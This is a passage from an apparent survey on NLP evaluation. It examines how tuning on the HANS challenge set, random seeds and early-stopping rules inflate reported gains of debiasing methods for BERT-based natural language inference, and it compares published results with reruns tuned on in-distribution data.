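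Sanh and colleagues replaced the hand-built bias-only model with a very small BERT, reasoning that a weak model mostly learns shortcuts. They list their settings but don't say what data they used to choose them. They did compare weak models of several sizes on HANS, and the results depended on size. With the largest weak model, the main model got 97% of the HANS non-entailments right but only 3% of the entailments, and its MNLI accuracy fell to 28%.

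Of the four, only Clark and colleagues clearly chose a setting on HANS. They did so for one method and called this "an important caveat to the results of this method". The selected w was 0.03 on HANS, 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD and 0.005 in two of their synthetic experiments. This 400-fold range suggests that w would be hard to set for a new bias, although the tasks and models differed too.

### How much the tuning was worth

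Learned-mixin +H with w = 0 is the same as learned-mixin, which scored 64.00 on HANS, so tuning w added 2.2 points. Example reweighting has nothing to tune but scored 3 points higher than the tuned method, so tuning on the test set doesn't guarantee a higher score than an untuned method gets.

Mahabadi and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of scores before and after tuning γ. They left γ at 2 for their main results, including the 7.4-point HANS gain in their list of contributions. They then tried γ at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and selected 3, which raised the score by another 2.7 points. They don't say which data they used to select γ, but they had just noted that HANS has no development set and that Clark and colleagues had selected on the test set.

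Both scores are averages of four runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.4 points, so lucky seeds probably don't explain most of the 2.7-point difference. The higher γ probably does work better on HANS, and there is some evidence that it might also work better on another bias. When Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias-only model that sees only the hypothesis, raising γ over a wide range of values improved accuracy on the hard examples of SNLI, another inference dataset.

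The tuning did change how their method compared with its rivals. They write that they tuned γ "to provide a fair comparison", because learned-mixin +H had been tuned. They report a lead of 2.8 points over Clark and colleagues, but that lead is over example reweighting, which Clark and colleagues had not tuned and which is the same loss with γ = 1. With γ left at 2, the lead was 0.07 points, so nearly all of the 2.8 points came from giving their method five tries at γ.

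### Why researchers tuned on the test set

The obvious alternative is to choose settings on MNLI, but that would have turned debiasing off. In the experiments by Mahabadi and colleagues, accuracy on MNLI went down as accuracy on HANS went up:

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.51 | 61.88 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 83.95 | 69.26 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 82.76 | 71.95 |

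A team that picked the method with the best MNLI score in this table would pick ordinary training. If it considered only the methods that Clark and colleagues tested, it would pick learned-mixin, which beat ordinary BERT by 0.05 points on MNLI but had the smallest gain on HANS. The shortcut is useful on MNLI, so a method that removes it will usually lose some accuracy there. Grand and Belinkov likewise argued against relying on in-distribution validation because it favors models with too little debiasing.

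HANS has no development set, but researchers could have made one by generating more examples from its templates. Tuning on those examples would still have leaked the direction of the bias into model selection.

Researchers also felt pressure to follow earlier papers. Grand and Belinkov worried that setting aside part of the test data for validation would make their results incomparable with previous work. Mahabadi and colleagues tuned on the test set because a competitor had. Once some published scores include such tuning, a team that doesn't do it is likely to look worse, even if its method is just as good.

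Clark and colleagues suggested that it would be better to tune on a development set with a related but different shift, but they didn't have one for any of their datasets. *Mixed Capacity Ensembles* comes close for HANS, which is about word overlap, by tuning on MNLI Hard, which is about clues in the hypothesis. The gain on HANS was only 3.4 points, the smallest in the table of studies. The comparison can't show whether reduced leakage explains the smaller gain, because the method is different too. The selection may also have involved some leakage. The researchers tried using the third and sixth layers of BERT for the smaller model in their ensemble and dropped these versions because they got no positive results, but they don't say which data they used to decide this.

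A separate result from Mahabadi and colleagues gives more direct reason to doubt that gains against one bias carry over to another. When they debiased BERT against clues in the hypothesis, its HANS score was 1.2 to 1.5 points lower than with ordinary training. Debiasing it against word overlap improved accuracy on hard MNLI examples by at most 0.4 points. They chose the bias to target in advance, so these results don't test methods for unknown biases, but they do show that success against one bias in MNLI is little evidence of success against another in the same dataset.

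### Three settings chosen on three test sets

Leakage matters more for Ghaddar and colleagues because they claim more for their method. It receives no description of the bias, and they suggest that it could generalize to "completely unknown OOD sets".

They attach a small classifier to one of the lower layers of BERT, where the model mostly represents words and syntax, and use it as the bias model. It trains at the same time as the main model. The method also adds random noise to the words that the bias model attends to most, to make the main model rely on them less. Three settings control all this:

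- the layer where the bias model is attached, searched from 2 to 5 and set to 3
- the confidence above which the bias model's prediction reduces a pair's weight in the main model's training, searched from 0.7 to 0.9 and set to 0.8
- the main model's confidence below which a pair counts for less in the bias model's training, searched from 0.5 to 0.7 and set to 0.5

The pair about the war has a bias probability of 0.95, which is above 0.8, so its weight in the main model's training drops to 0.05. If the bias model had given it 0.79, the pair would have kept its full weight.

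With these settings, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.2% on HANS, from 55.1% to 63.8% on FEVER Symmetric (a fact-checking test set in which the wording of the claim no longer gives away the answer), and from 33.5% to 46.5% on PAWS. MNLI accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Each score is an average over six seeds, and the standard deviation on HANS was 0.2, so seed variation is not the main concern.

Ghaddar and colleagues agree that tuning on the test sets is "not ideal". They defend the choice by saying that they used one configuration for all three tasks and that other settings did about as well.

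Sharing a configuration limits how closely it can fit any one test set, but only when the test sets favor different settings. *Mixed Capacity Ensembles* took the same precaution earlier, using one value of its main setting for every task. Its appendix compares this with tuning the setting separately for each task. Separate tuning raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points on four image datasets but changed nothing on language inference, because the shared value was already the best one for that task.

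It also doesn't make any of the test sets unseen. Ghaddar and colleagues had looked at all three when they chose the configuration, so its success on all three partly reflects that selection. HANS and PAWS are also both about word overlap, so the three sets cover only about two kinds of bias. Without any new data, they could have run a better test by choosing the settings on two sets and reporting the result on the third, for each set in turn.

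Ghaddar and colleagues report that other settings performed roughly equally well, provided that the layer was 3 or 4, the first threshold was at least 0.8 and the second was 0.5. They don't give the step size of their search, but if it was 0.1 for both thresholds, only 4 of the 36 combinations meet these conditions. It is reassuring that the result doesn't depend on one lucky combination. But they used the test sets to find this range of settings, and they don't report how the method does outside it. Someone facing an unknown bias would have to guess which settings to use.

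It is therefore unclear how much of the 8.8-point gain on HANS came from tuning. In the two earlier papers, tuning a single setting added 2.2 and 2.7 points. If the effect was similar here, most of the gain over ordinary BERT would remain, at least on HANS, but the lead over other methods might not. The best competing method in their comparison scored 69.7, only 1.5 points lower, and the comparison leaves out the 71.95 that Mahabadi and colleagues reached by tuning γ.

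The baseline had no such advantage. Its scores on MNLI, HANS and both FEVER sets match those of Sanh and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests that Ghaddar and colleagues copied them. Ghaddar and colleagues propose future work on finding substitute data for choosing hyperparameters and on removing the hyperparameters altogether.

### A 2025 method and the standing of HANS today

Four years later, it was still hard to tell from a paper how its authors had chosen their settings. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, first train an ordinary BERT model and find the three words in each example that most affect its prediction. They then train a new model and randomly mask those words, more often when a small bias-only model can confidently predict the label from them alone. The loss is

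loss = ordinary loss + λ · D

where D measures how much the new model's predictions differ between the original and masked versions. A large λ discourages it from depending on the masked words.

DBR raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% without lowering it on MNLI. Li and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for language inference and paraphrases and to 3 for fact-checking, and trained for 12 epochs (passes through the data). They don't explain how they chose these values. The only development set they describe as being for "fine-tuning" is the one for fact-checking. They may not have used HANS to choose the values, but a reader can't check this. Using the same settings for every task would have been some evidence that they hadn't, but λ differed between tasks.

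Six of the nine methods in their comparison score within 0.6 points of each other on HANS (68.1% to 68.7%). Tuning one setting has raised scores by more than 2 points, so the order of these six is almost no evidence of which method is best.

All the HANS scores in this section come from MNLI-trained versions of BERT, a model from 2018. Li and colleagues designed DBR for models of this type and leave large language models such as Llama 2 to future work. The scores are useful evidence of how selection affects a reported gain, but they don't measure how often word overlap misleads a current language model. Testing a current model on HANS wouldn't settle that either, because the HANS sentences are public and may be in its training data, so a high score could reflect familiarity with the templates.

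## Random seeds and stopping points on HANS

The debiasing methods tested on HANS scored roughly 3 to 10 points higher than ordinary BERT. The random seed and when training stops can change a HANS score by as much.

### One hundred runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and lasted three epochs. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

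On MNLI's development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. They were also consistently good at the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the right answer. The differences appeared where the shortcuts fail:

| HANS examples where the shortcut fails | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
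| Lexical overlap, all five sentence types | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| – passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The swapped sentences, such as the earlier pair about the doctors and the lawyer, are easy for people. The model from one run got two thirds of them right, and the model from another got none right.

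The lexical overlap examples in the first row make up a sixth of HANS, so going from 5% to 55% on them adds 8.3 points to the total score. The category averages imply a mean of about 57% on all of HANS. The standard deviation of the total score would be about 2 points if the categories vary independently, and about 3 if the three rows for whole categories rise and fall together. By the formula for the best of m runs, the best of 20 runs would then score 4 to 6 points above the average, which is more than some debiasing methods gained.

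Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, looked for the cause of this instability. They split the variance of a model's accuracy between runs into two parts. If C_i is 1 when a run gets example i right and 0 when it doesn't, then for N examples

variance of accuracy = (1/N²) · [Σ Var(C_i) + Σ Cov(C_i, C_j)]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different examples. The first part is the randomness of each prediction on its own. The second is large when many predictions change together, and Zhou and colleagues found that it accounts for most of the instability.

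This effect is strong on HANS's 1,000 swapped sentences. If each run had a 19% chance of getting each sentence right, independently of the others, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs. The actual standard deviation is 17 points, about what five independent examples would give. Most of a run's 1,000 answers depend on whether it has picked up something about subjects and objects.

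MNLI scores are little help in finding runs that do well on HANS. Zhou and colleagues found that scores at successive checkpoints correlated above 0.95 among the standard validation sets, but only weakly between those sets and challenge sets. A team that reports a single run with an unusually high HANS score therefore either got lucky or used HANS scores to choose the run.

### Why HANS accuracy keeps rising after MNLI accuracy levels off

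Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on MNLI leveled off around the third epoch, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Their BERT models averaged 62.5% on HANS, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five seeds. They compare this with 53.8% in the study that introduced HANS.

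Their explanation is that BERT learns slowly from the rare training pairs that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The training loss on pairs like these took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply when they removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap from the training data, but not when they removed the same number of pairs at random.

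This makes the usual stopping rule a poor fit for robustness. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation data, and 727 pairs out of 392,702 have almost no influence on that choice. Using validation loss rather than accuracy would also stop training while the model is still improving on HANS. In these experiments, the loss rose in later epochs while accuracy stayed about the same, possibly because the model became less confident in answers that were still correct. If the probability of the correct label drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer doesn't change.

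### A gain that depended on the stopping rule

Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, where they compared the ordinary loss, cross-entropy, with plain focal loss. Plain focal loss weights each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the main model's own probability for the correct label. Unlike the debiased version that Mahabadi and colleagues used, it therefore requires no knowledge of the bias.

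They trained BERT on MNLI for up to ten epochs, five times for each of six values of γ, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. For validation they used a part of MNLI whose texts come from different genres than the training data, hoping this would make validation more relevant to unfamiliar data. They later also reported results without early stopping.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
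|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, cross-entropy (γ = 0) | 83.82 | 52.20 | 99.6 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping, focal loss, γ = 5 | 82.65 | 59.54 | 92.0 | 27.1 |
| Early stopping, focal loss, γ = 10 | 81.84 | 56.22 | 19.8 | 92.7 |
| No early stopping, cross-entropy | 84.14 | 64.76 | – | – |
| No early stopping, focal loss, γ = 0.5 | 84.10 | 65.22 | – | – |

Focal loss gained 7.3 points on HANS with early stopping and 0.5 without it. Dropping early stopping raised the baseline by 12.6 points, more than any debiasing method discussed so far gained over its own baseline. On MNLI, the same change added only 0.3 points, so someone who looked only at MNLI would hardly have noticed it.

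The gain of 7.3 is unlikely to be luck, because its standard error is about 1.5 points, but the gain of 0.5 could easily be. Rajič and colleagues acknowledge that they chose γ on HANS for this comparison, as earlier papers had done. An average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points here. If they tried the same five nonzero values of γ as before and none helped, we would still expect the best of the five averages to beat the baseline by about 0.5 points.

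Both comparisons treat the two losses alike, so unequal treatment does not explain why the gain from focal loss is so much larger in one than in the other. A plausible explanation is that focal loss and longer training both give the model more opportunity to learn from the few pairs that contradict the shortcut, so focal loss adds little once the model has trained long enough to learn them anyway. Rajič and colleagues suspect that early stopping left their models undertrained. They conclude that focal loss alone is not a good remedy and recommend methods that estimate the bias.

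The team had a respectable reason for stopping early. They noticed that later epochs did better on the test sets, but nothing in their validation data justified training longer. Extending training because HANS scores go up would be model selection leakage, even if the team changed nothing else. Using a fixed number of epochs from earlier work is less of a problem, although someone may have picked that number with HANS in mind.

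### One score against seven baselines

Example reweighting, as Clark and colleagues tested it, scored 69.19 on HANS. How large a gain this is depends on which ordinary BERT model it is compared with:

| Source of the ordinary BERT score | HANS | Apparent gain from reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rajič and colleagues, early stopping | 52.20 | 17.0 |
| The study that introduced HANS | 53.8 | 15.4 |
| McCoy, Min and Linzen, 100 runs | about 57 | about 12 |
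| Utama and colleagues, September 2020 | 61.5 | 7.7 |
| Clark and colleagues | 62.40 | 6.8 |
| Tu and colleagues | 62.5 | 6.7 |
| Rajič and colleagues, no early stopping | 64.76 | 4.4 |

Only the 6.8 comes from comparing two models in the same study. The 7.7 comes from a table by Utama and colleagues, who took the reweighting score from Clark and colleagues but trained their own baseline. The 4.4, from a similar table by Rajič and colleagues, is the smallest of these figures but not necessarily the most accurate. Its baseline was trained for ten epochs, while Clark and colleagues ran reweighting on BERT's default settings, and reweighting might also have improved with longer training. Someone would have to train both for equally long to find out.

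Copying gains between papers can also introduce errors. The table by Rajič and colleagues lists a product-of-experts model with a HANS score of 67.9 and a gain of 6.4 over their baseline of 64.76, but the difference between those scores is 3.1. Utama and colleagues had printed a gain of 6.4 for the same model, which is correct for their baseline of 61.5, so the gain was probably copied along with the score. The error makes product-of-experts look 2 points better than reweighting, although its score is 1.3 points lower. The other gains in the table match their scores, but recomputing such gains is safer than relying on the printed ones.

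### Expected score as a function of the number of tries

Even with a common baseline, a comparison can depend on how many settings each side tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the validation score a team should expect from the best of n tries, for every n up to the number it actually ran. The formula for the best of m runs does something similar but assumes a normal distribution. Their estimate uses the observed scores instead:

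expected best of n = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of tries that scored at most v, or strictly less than v. The bracket is the probability that v is the highest of n scores.

Suppose a team tries five random settings of a new method and gets validation scores of 58, 62, 65, 68 and 72. Five settings of the baseline give 65, 66, 67, 68 and 69. (These numbers are invented.) For n = 2, the chance that both draws of the new method are at most 68 is (4/5)² = 0.64, and the chance that both are below 68 is (3/5)² = 0.36. The best of the two is therefore 68 with a probability of 0.28. Doing this for every score gives the first two rows of the table:

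| Number of tries (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, original estimate | 65.0 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Baseline, original estimate | 67.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.6 |
| New method, corrected estimate | 65.0 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 72.0 |
| Baseline, corrected estimate | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The baseline is expected to win by 2 points when each method gets one try, but the new method wins, 72 to 69, when each gets five tries and only the best score counts. A paper that reported only these two maxima would hide that the baseline is the better choice for anyone limited to a single try.

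Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimate is too low on average, because it draws scores with replacement and the "best of two" sometimes compares a try with itself. The corrected rows use their version, which averages the maximum over every set of n different tries. In the example, this changes which method leads at n = 2. Tang and colleagues also warn against the bootstrap, a common way of putting error bars on these curves by resampling the observed scores. In simulations with 50 tries, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

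The budget can change the result of real comparisons too. On a sentiment task with five classes, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets of up to about ten tries, and lower expected accuracy for larger budgets. They also say that if the method with fewer tries wins, giving it more would not reverse the result, but if the method with more tries wins, the reason may be the method, the budget or both.

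If the validation scores come from HANS, such a curve shows how much tuning on HANS raised the score, but it does not estimate performance on an unknown bias.

### What a paper has to report

Few papers used to give readers enough information to judge a reported gain. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a major language processing conference. They found that 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings they had tried, and 10% reported the distribution of their scores.

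To judge a gain on HANS, a reader needs the number of seeds, the mean and the standard deviation. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports both the mean over five seeds (70.5%) and the best seed (71.3%), so readers can tell which is which. Five seeds are often too few to detect small differences. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 2 points, each needs eight runs for a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors. If the standard deviation is 3.4 points, as Tu and colleagues measured for BERT, each method needs 24 runs.

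Papers should describe the stopping rule in more detail than "we selected on the development set". Tu and colleagues and Rajič and colleagues both selected checkpoints on MNLI validation data, yet their ordinary BERT models scored 62.5 and 52.2 on HANS. Tu and colleagues don't specify whether they used accuracy or loss. Researchers should report the quantity they monitored, the data they measured it on and the maximum number of epochs. If they trained for a fixed number of epochs, they should explain how they chose that number.

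The baseline needs the same code, stopping rule and number of tries as the new method. Even in ordinary training, the choice of stopping point alone made a difference of 12.6 points on HANS. Tuning the stopping point on HANS would leak information into the baseline as well. A team can avoid this by fixing the number of epochs in advance, or by reporting both methods at several stopping points so readers can see whether the new method's gain remains after longer training.

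## Language inference methods tuned without the challenge set

Researchers can avoid tuning on HANS by using a method with no debiasing strength to set, or by choosing the settings with a rule that needs only training data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych tried both in 2020. Another team later reran several debiasing methods, tuning them only on in-distribution data, and some of the published gains disappeared.

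### A loss with no strength setting

Utama and colleagues introduced confidence regularization in *Mind the Trade-off*. It starts with a teacher, an ordinary BERT model trained on MNLI, which gives each label j of a training pair a probability t_j. As before, b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. The method flattens the teacher's probabilities by an amount that depends on b:

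s_j = t_j^(1 − b) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b)

A second BERT model learns to reproduce s instead of the original label. In s, the teacher's probabilities are almost unchanged when b is close to 0, and each of the three labels gets about a third when b is close to 1.

Suppose the teacher gives entailment 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The target for entailment falls to 0.37 if b is 0.95, but only to 0.89 if b is 0.025. Example reweighting would nearly discard the pair with b = 0.95, while confidence regularization keeps it and trains the model to be unsure about it.

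The bias-only model determines how much to flatten the teacher's probabilities for each pair, so there is no γ or w to choose. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS and stayed at 84.3% on MNLI. Some of the gain on HANS had nothing to do with word overlap. The second model scored 64.4% there when it learned from the teacher's unflattened probabilities, without a bias-only model.

Word overlap is still a known bias in this experiment, because the bias-only model uses handmade overlap features.

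The same paper also shows how leakage can spread through default settings. Utama and colleagues had no development set for tuning learned-mixin, so they kept its default penalty for MNLI, the value that Clark and colleagues had selected on HANS.

### Settings chosen from the training data

Later in 2020, Utama and colleagues replaced the handmade bias-only model with a copy of BERT trained on very little data. They call this self-debiasing.

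The idea came from an experiment with a planted bias. A number code was added to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs and matched the label in 60% to 90% of those pairs. Early in training, BERT was almost always right on test pairs with a correct code and almost always wrong on pairs with a misleading one. This suggested that a BERT model with little training relies mostly on shortcuts, so the examples it confidently gets right are probably the biased ones.

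They still had to decide how little training to give this shallow model. They searched 20 combinations of sample size and number of epochs for one that met two conditions:

- accuracy of around 60% to 70% on training examples the shallow model had not seen
- confidence above 0.9 in more than 90% of its predictions

For MNLI, this led to 2,000 examples and three epochs. Neither condition requires a challenge set.

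Because the shallow model may flag too many examples, they also tried annealing, which gradually weakens the debiasing during training. It raises the shallow model's probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to a final value a, and rescales them. With a = 0, training ends with the ordinary loss. They used a = 0.8 for every task.

Ordinary BERT scored 61.5 on HANS in these experiments. The debiased models scored:

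| Loss | Handmade bias-only model | Self-debiasing | Self-debiasing with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

Without a description of the bias, self-debiasing gained 5.3 to 8.2 points, on average less than a point below the gains with a handmade model.

Utama and colleagues also tested confidence regularization on four other inference datasets, without retuning it for any of them:

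| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Handmade bias-only model | Self-debiasing | Self-debiasing with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Self-debiasing gained about 1.1 points on average, while the version aimed at word overlap gained 0.4 and did worse than ordinary BERT on two datasets. We should expect smaller gains here than on HANS because, unlike HANS, these datasets weren't designed to make a shortcut fail. The table has no standard deviations, so the half-point differences could be noise.

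### What may still have leaked

Utama and colleagues write that they tuned these settings without using any information about the challenge sets. The selection rule supports this, since they derived it from a planted number code, not from word overlap. But they had already published results on HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric for product of experts and confidence regularization, so they built self-debiasing on losses they knew worked on those test sets. Only the way of finding biased examples was new.

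They also checked whether the shallow model reliably picks up shortcuts. They trained ten shallow models and tested each on two groups of MNLI pairs, those that a handmade overlap classifier got right and those it got wrong. The models scored 79% to 85% on the first group and 56% to 59% on the second. They concede in a footnote that this check may seem "against the spirit of not using prior knowledge about the biases". It does little harm if they ran it after fixing the settings. But if a bad result would have led them to change the rule, then they had already screened the rule for word overlap before testing it on HANS.

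Accounts differ on how a = 0.8 was chosen. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) states that Utama and colleagues tuned this value on out-of-distribution tests. Utama and colleagues compare six values of a on PAWS, but they present the comparison as an analysis of a value they had already chosen.

### Reruns with in-distribution tuning

Honda and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how earlier methods perform without challenge-set tuning. They reran the methods from public code, using in-distribution development data to choose the best epoch and, for self-debiased confidence regularization, the annealing setting. They left all other settings at their published values.

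The reruns include four other methods for unknown shortcuts. JTT gives more weight to training examples that a weak first model gets wrong. RISK treats shortcuts as redundant features and tries to remove them. EIIL sorts the training data into groups that seem to share a shortcut and then applies invariant risk minimization, which looks for a classifier that is optimal in every group. BAI repeats this with several levels of groups. The last two methods in the table only correct for uneven label frequencies. All scores are averages over five seeds, with the change from ordinary BERT in brackets:

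| Method | HANS | PAWS | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | FEVER-Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 55.2 | 36.7 | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| Confidence regularization, self-debiased | 63.7 (+8.5) | 31.0 (−5.7) | 59.7 (+1.2) | 66.5 (+1.4) |
| JTT | 57.3 (+2.1) | 36.0 (−0.7) | 53.0 (−5.5) | 60.3 (−4.8) |
| RISK | 56.3 (+1.1) | 34.8 (−1.9) | 58.9 (+0.4) | 65.9 (+0.8) |
| EIIL | 61.5 (+6.3) | 31.0 (−5.7) | 56.2 (−2.3) | 63.8 (−1.3) |
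| BAI | 62.0 (+6.8) | 31.2 (−5.5) | 56.0 (−2.5) | 63.6 (−1.5) |
| GroupDRO, grouped by label | 57.7 (+2.5) | 34.6 (−2.1) | 62.1 (+3.6) | 67.9 (+2.8) |
| ReWeightCRT | 55.8 (+0.6) | 32.0 (−4.7) | 61.3 (+2.8) | 66.9 (+1.8) |

Honda and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods don't improve out-of-distribution performance much when tuned without the challenge set. This is true of PAWS, where every method did worse than ordinary BERT, but too pessimistic about HANS, where three of the five shortcut methods gained 6 to 9 points, or about three to four standard errors.

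Two of the original papers had reported broader gains. *Less is Better* (2022), which introduced RISK, reported large improvements on all three tasks, but in the reruns RISK was within 2 points of ordinary BERT on every test set. *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) also reported that BAI was effective on all three tasks, but the reruns reproduced only its gain on HANS.

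For self-debiased confidence regularization with annealing, the original and rerun scores can be set side by side:

| Test set | Original: BERT → method | Gain | Rerun: BERT → method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.5 → 67.1 | +5.6 | 55.2 → 63.7 | +8.5 |
| PAWS | about 36.8 → 40.4 | +3.6 | 36.7 → 31.0 | −5.7 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 63.1 → 66.0 | +2.9 | v1: 58.5 → 59.7; v2: 65.1 → 66.5 | +1.2; +1.4 |

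The original PAWS figures need a conversion, because Utama and colleagues reported an F1 score for each class instead of accuracy. If the two F1 scores are F and G, then

accuracy = 1 − 1 / (1 + F/(2 − 2F) + G/(2 − 2G))

This is approximate when scores are averaged over several runs, but it gives 36.8% for the original BERT baseline, almost exactly what Honda and colleagues measured. The baselines on PAWS therefore agree, but the method's gain became a loss.

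### How much of the change came from tuning

A lower score in a rerun doesn't by itself measure leakage. On HANS, the debiased model scored 3.4 points lower in the rerun than in the original paper, but ordinary BERT scored 6.3 points lower. Ordinary BERT has no debiasing setting that anyone could have tuned, so something else in the training must have changed.

The learning rate is one factor that could have inflated or reduced the 8.5-point gain. Honda and colleagues used 0.00002 for their own models, apparently including the BERT baseline, while *Mind the Trade-off* used 0.00005 for MNLI. The rerun methods kept their published settings, so some of them may have trained at a different rate from the baseline.

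The stopping point made little difference to self-debiased confidence regularization. Honda and colleagues also tested the model from the last training epoch, which scored the same on HANS and PAWS and slightly lower on FEVER-Symmetric.

That leaves the annealing setting as the main deliberate change for this method. In-distribution tuning may well lead to stronger annealing, which moves the loss closer to ordinary training and restores in-distribution accuracy. When Utama and colleagues varied the setting with example reweighting, stronger annealing shrank the gain on PAWS. But at worst the score fell to the level of ordinary BERT, and the rerun scored 5.7 points below that. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Another possible cause is that Honda and colleagues had to modify the code for this method, JTT and the two label-frequency methods to cover all the datasets.

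The evidence for leakage is clearer with RISK. According to Honda and colleagues, the RISK study reported its best in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores from different epochs. The stopping point can change a HANS score considerably, so choosing it on the test set probably explains much of why RISK's gains vanished, but measuring that effect would require a rerun that changed only the epoch.

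The reruns may also understate the effect of leakage, because most settings came from the original papers. If researchers chose those settings using HANS, the rerun scores still benefit. Honda and colleagues list the EIIL and BAI papers among those that discuss the need for out-of-distribution tuning data as a limitation. So these two methods' gains on HANS don't show what they would achieve if tuned from scratch on MNLI.

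Small differences on the other two test sets deserve little weight. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) reports 677 pairs in the version of PAWS built from Quora questions and 712 in each FEVER-Symmetric set. At these sizes, the sampling error of a single score is about 1.8 points. Testing two models on the same pairs reduces the sampling error in the difference between their scores, but running more seeds would not remove it.

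Methods can also improve on FEVER-Symmetric without addressing any shortcut, because FEVER's training data have about twice as many supported claims as refuted ones, while the test sets have equal numbers. GroupDRO and ReWeightCRT gained 2 to 4 points by correcting for this imbalance.

### A method designed for in-distribution tuning

Honda and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their own method. They replace BERT's final classifier with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that weights the experts for each input. A penalty pushes the router to send different inputs to different experts, which is meant to make the experts learn different shortcuts. At test time, the method drops the router. For each label, it takes the lowest probability that any expert assigns, then predicts the label whose lowest probability is highest.

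Suppose there are only two labels, and three experts give entailment probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.05. Their average is 0.62, so averaging would predict entailment. The method instead compares the lowest probability each label receives, which is 0.05 for entailment and 0.10 for non-entailment. It therefore predicts non-entailment, even though two of the three experts strongly favor entailment.

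They chose the number of experts and the penalty strength by minimizing the classification loss plus the penalty on in-distribution data. The method scored 67.2 on HANS, 12.0 points above their BERT baseline, and 55.7 on PAWS, a gain of 19.0. The gains on FEVER-Symmetric were 3.3 and 2.3.

In-distribution accuracy alone could not have guided this choice, because it ranged only from 84.1% to 84.5% across the seven settings they compared on MNLI, while the HANS score ranged from 58.1 to 67.2. The setting they had selected in advance scored highest on HANS, which is encouraging. But the runner-up scored 65.2 and the standard deviations were around 5 points, so the selected setting may have come first by chance.

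The method also lowers scores by 3.4 points on MNLI and 7.7 on Quora Question Pairs, the training data for the PAWS experiment. Honda and colleagues suggest using it only when the router's behavior indicates that the inputs have changed. The penalty was 0.017 on MNLI development data and 0.633 on HANS, so the change would be easy to notice there. On FEVER the change was small and in the opposite direction, and they acknowledge that setting a threshold may be difficult in such cases.

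### Tests on biases the methods did not target

All of these reruns use the standard challenge sets, which researchers had known for years. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) tested more broadly in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, training models on SNLI and averaging their accuracy over 14 other inference datasets. The debiasing methods targeted clues in the hypothesis, and the main model was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network than BERT.

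| Method | SNLI | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.4 | 50.5 |
| Product of experts | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Learned-mixin | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Example weighting | 75.4 | 49.9 |

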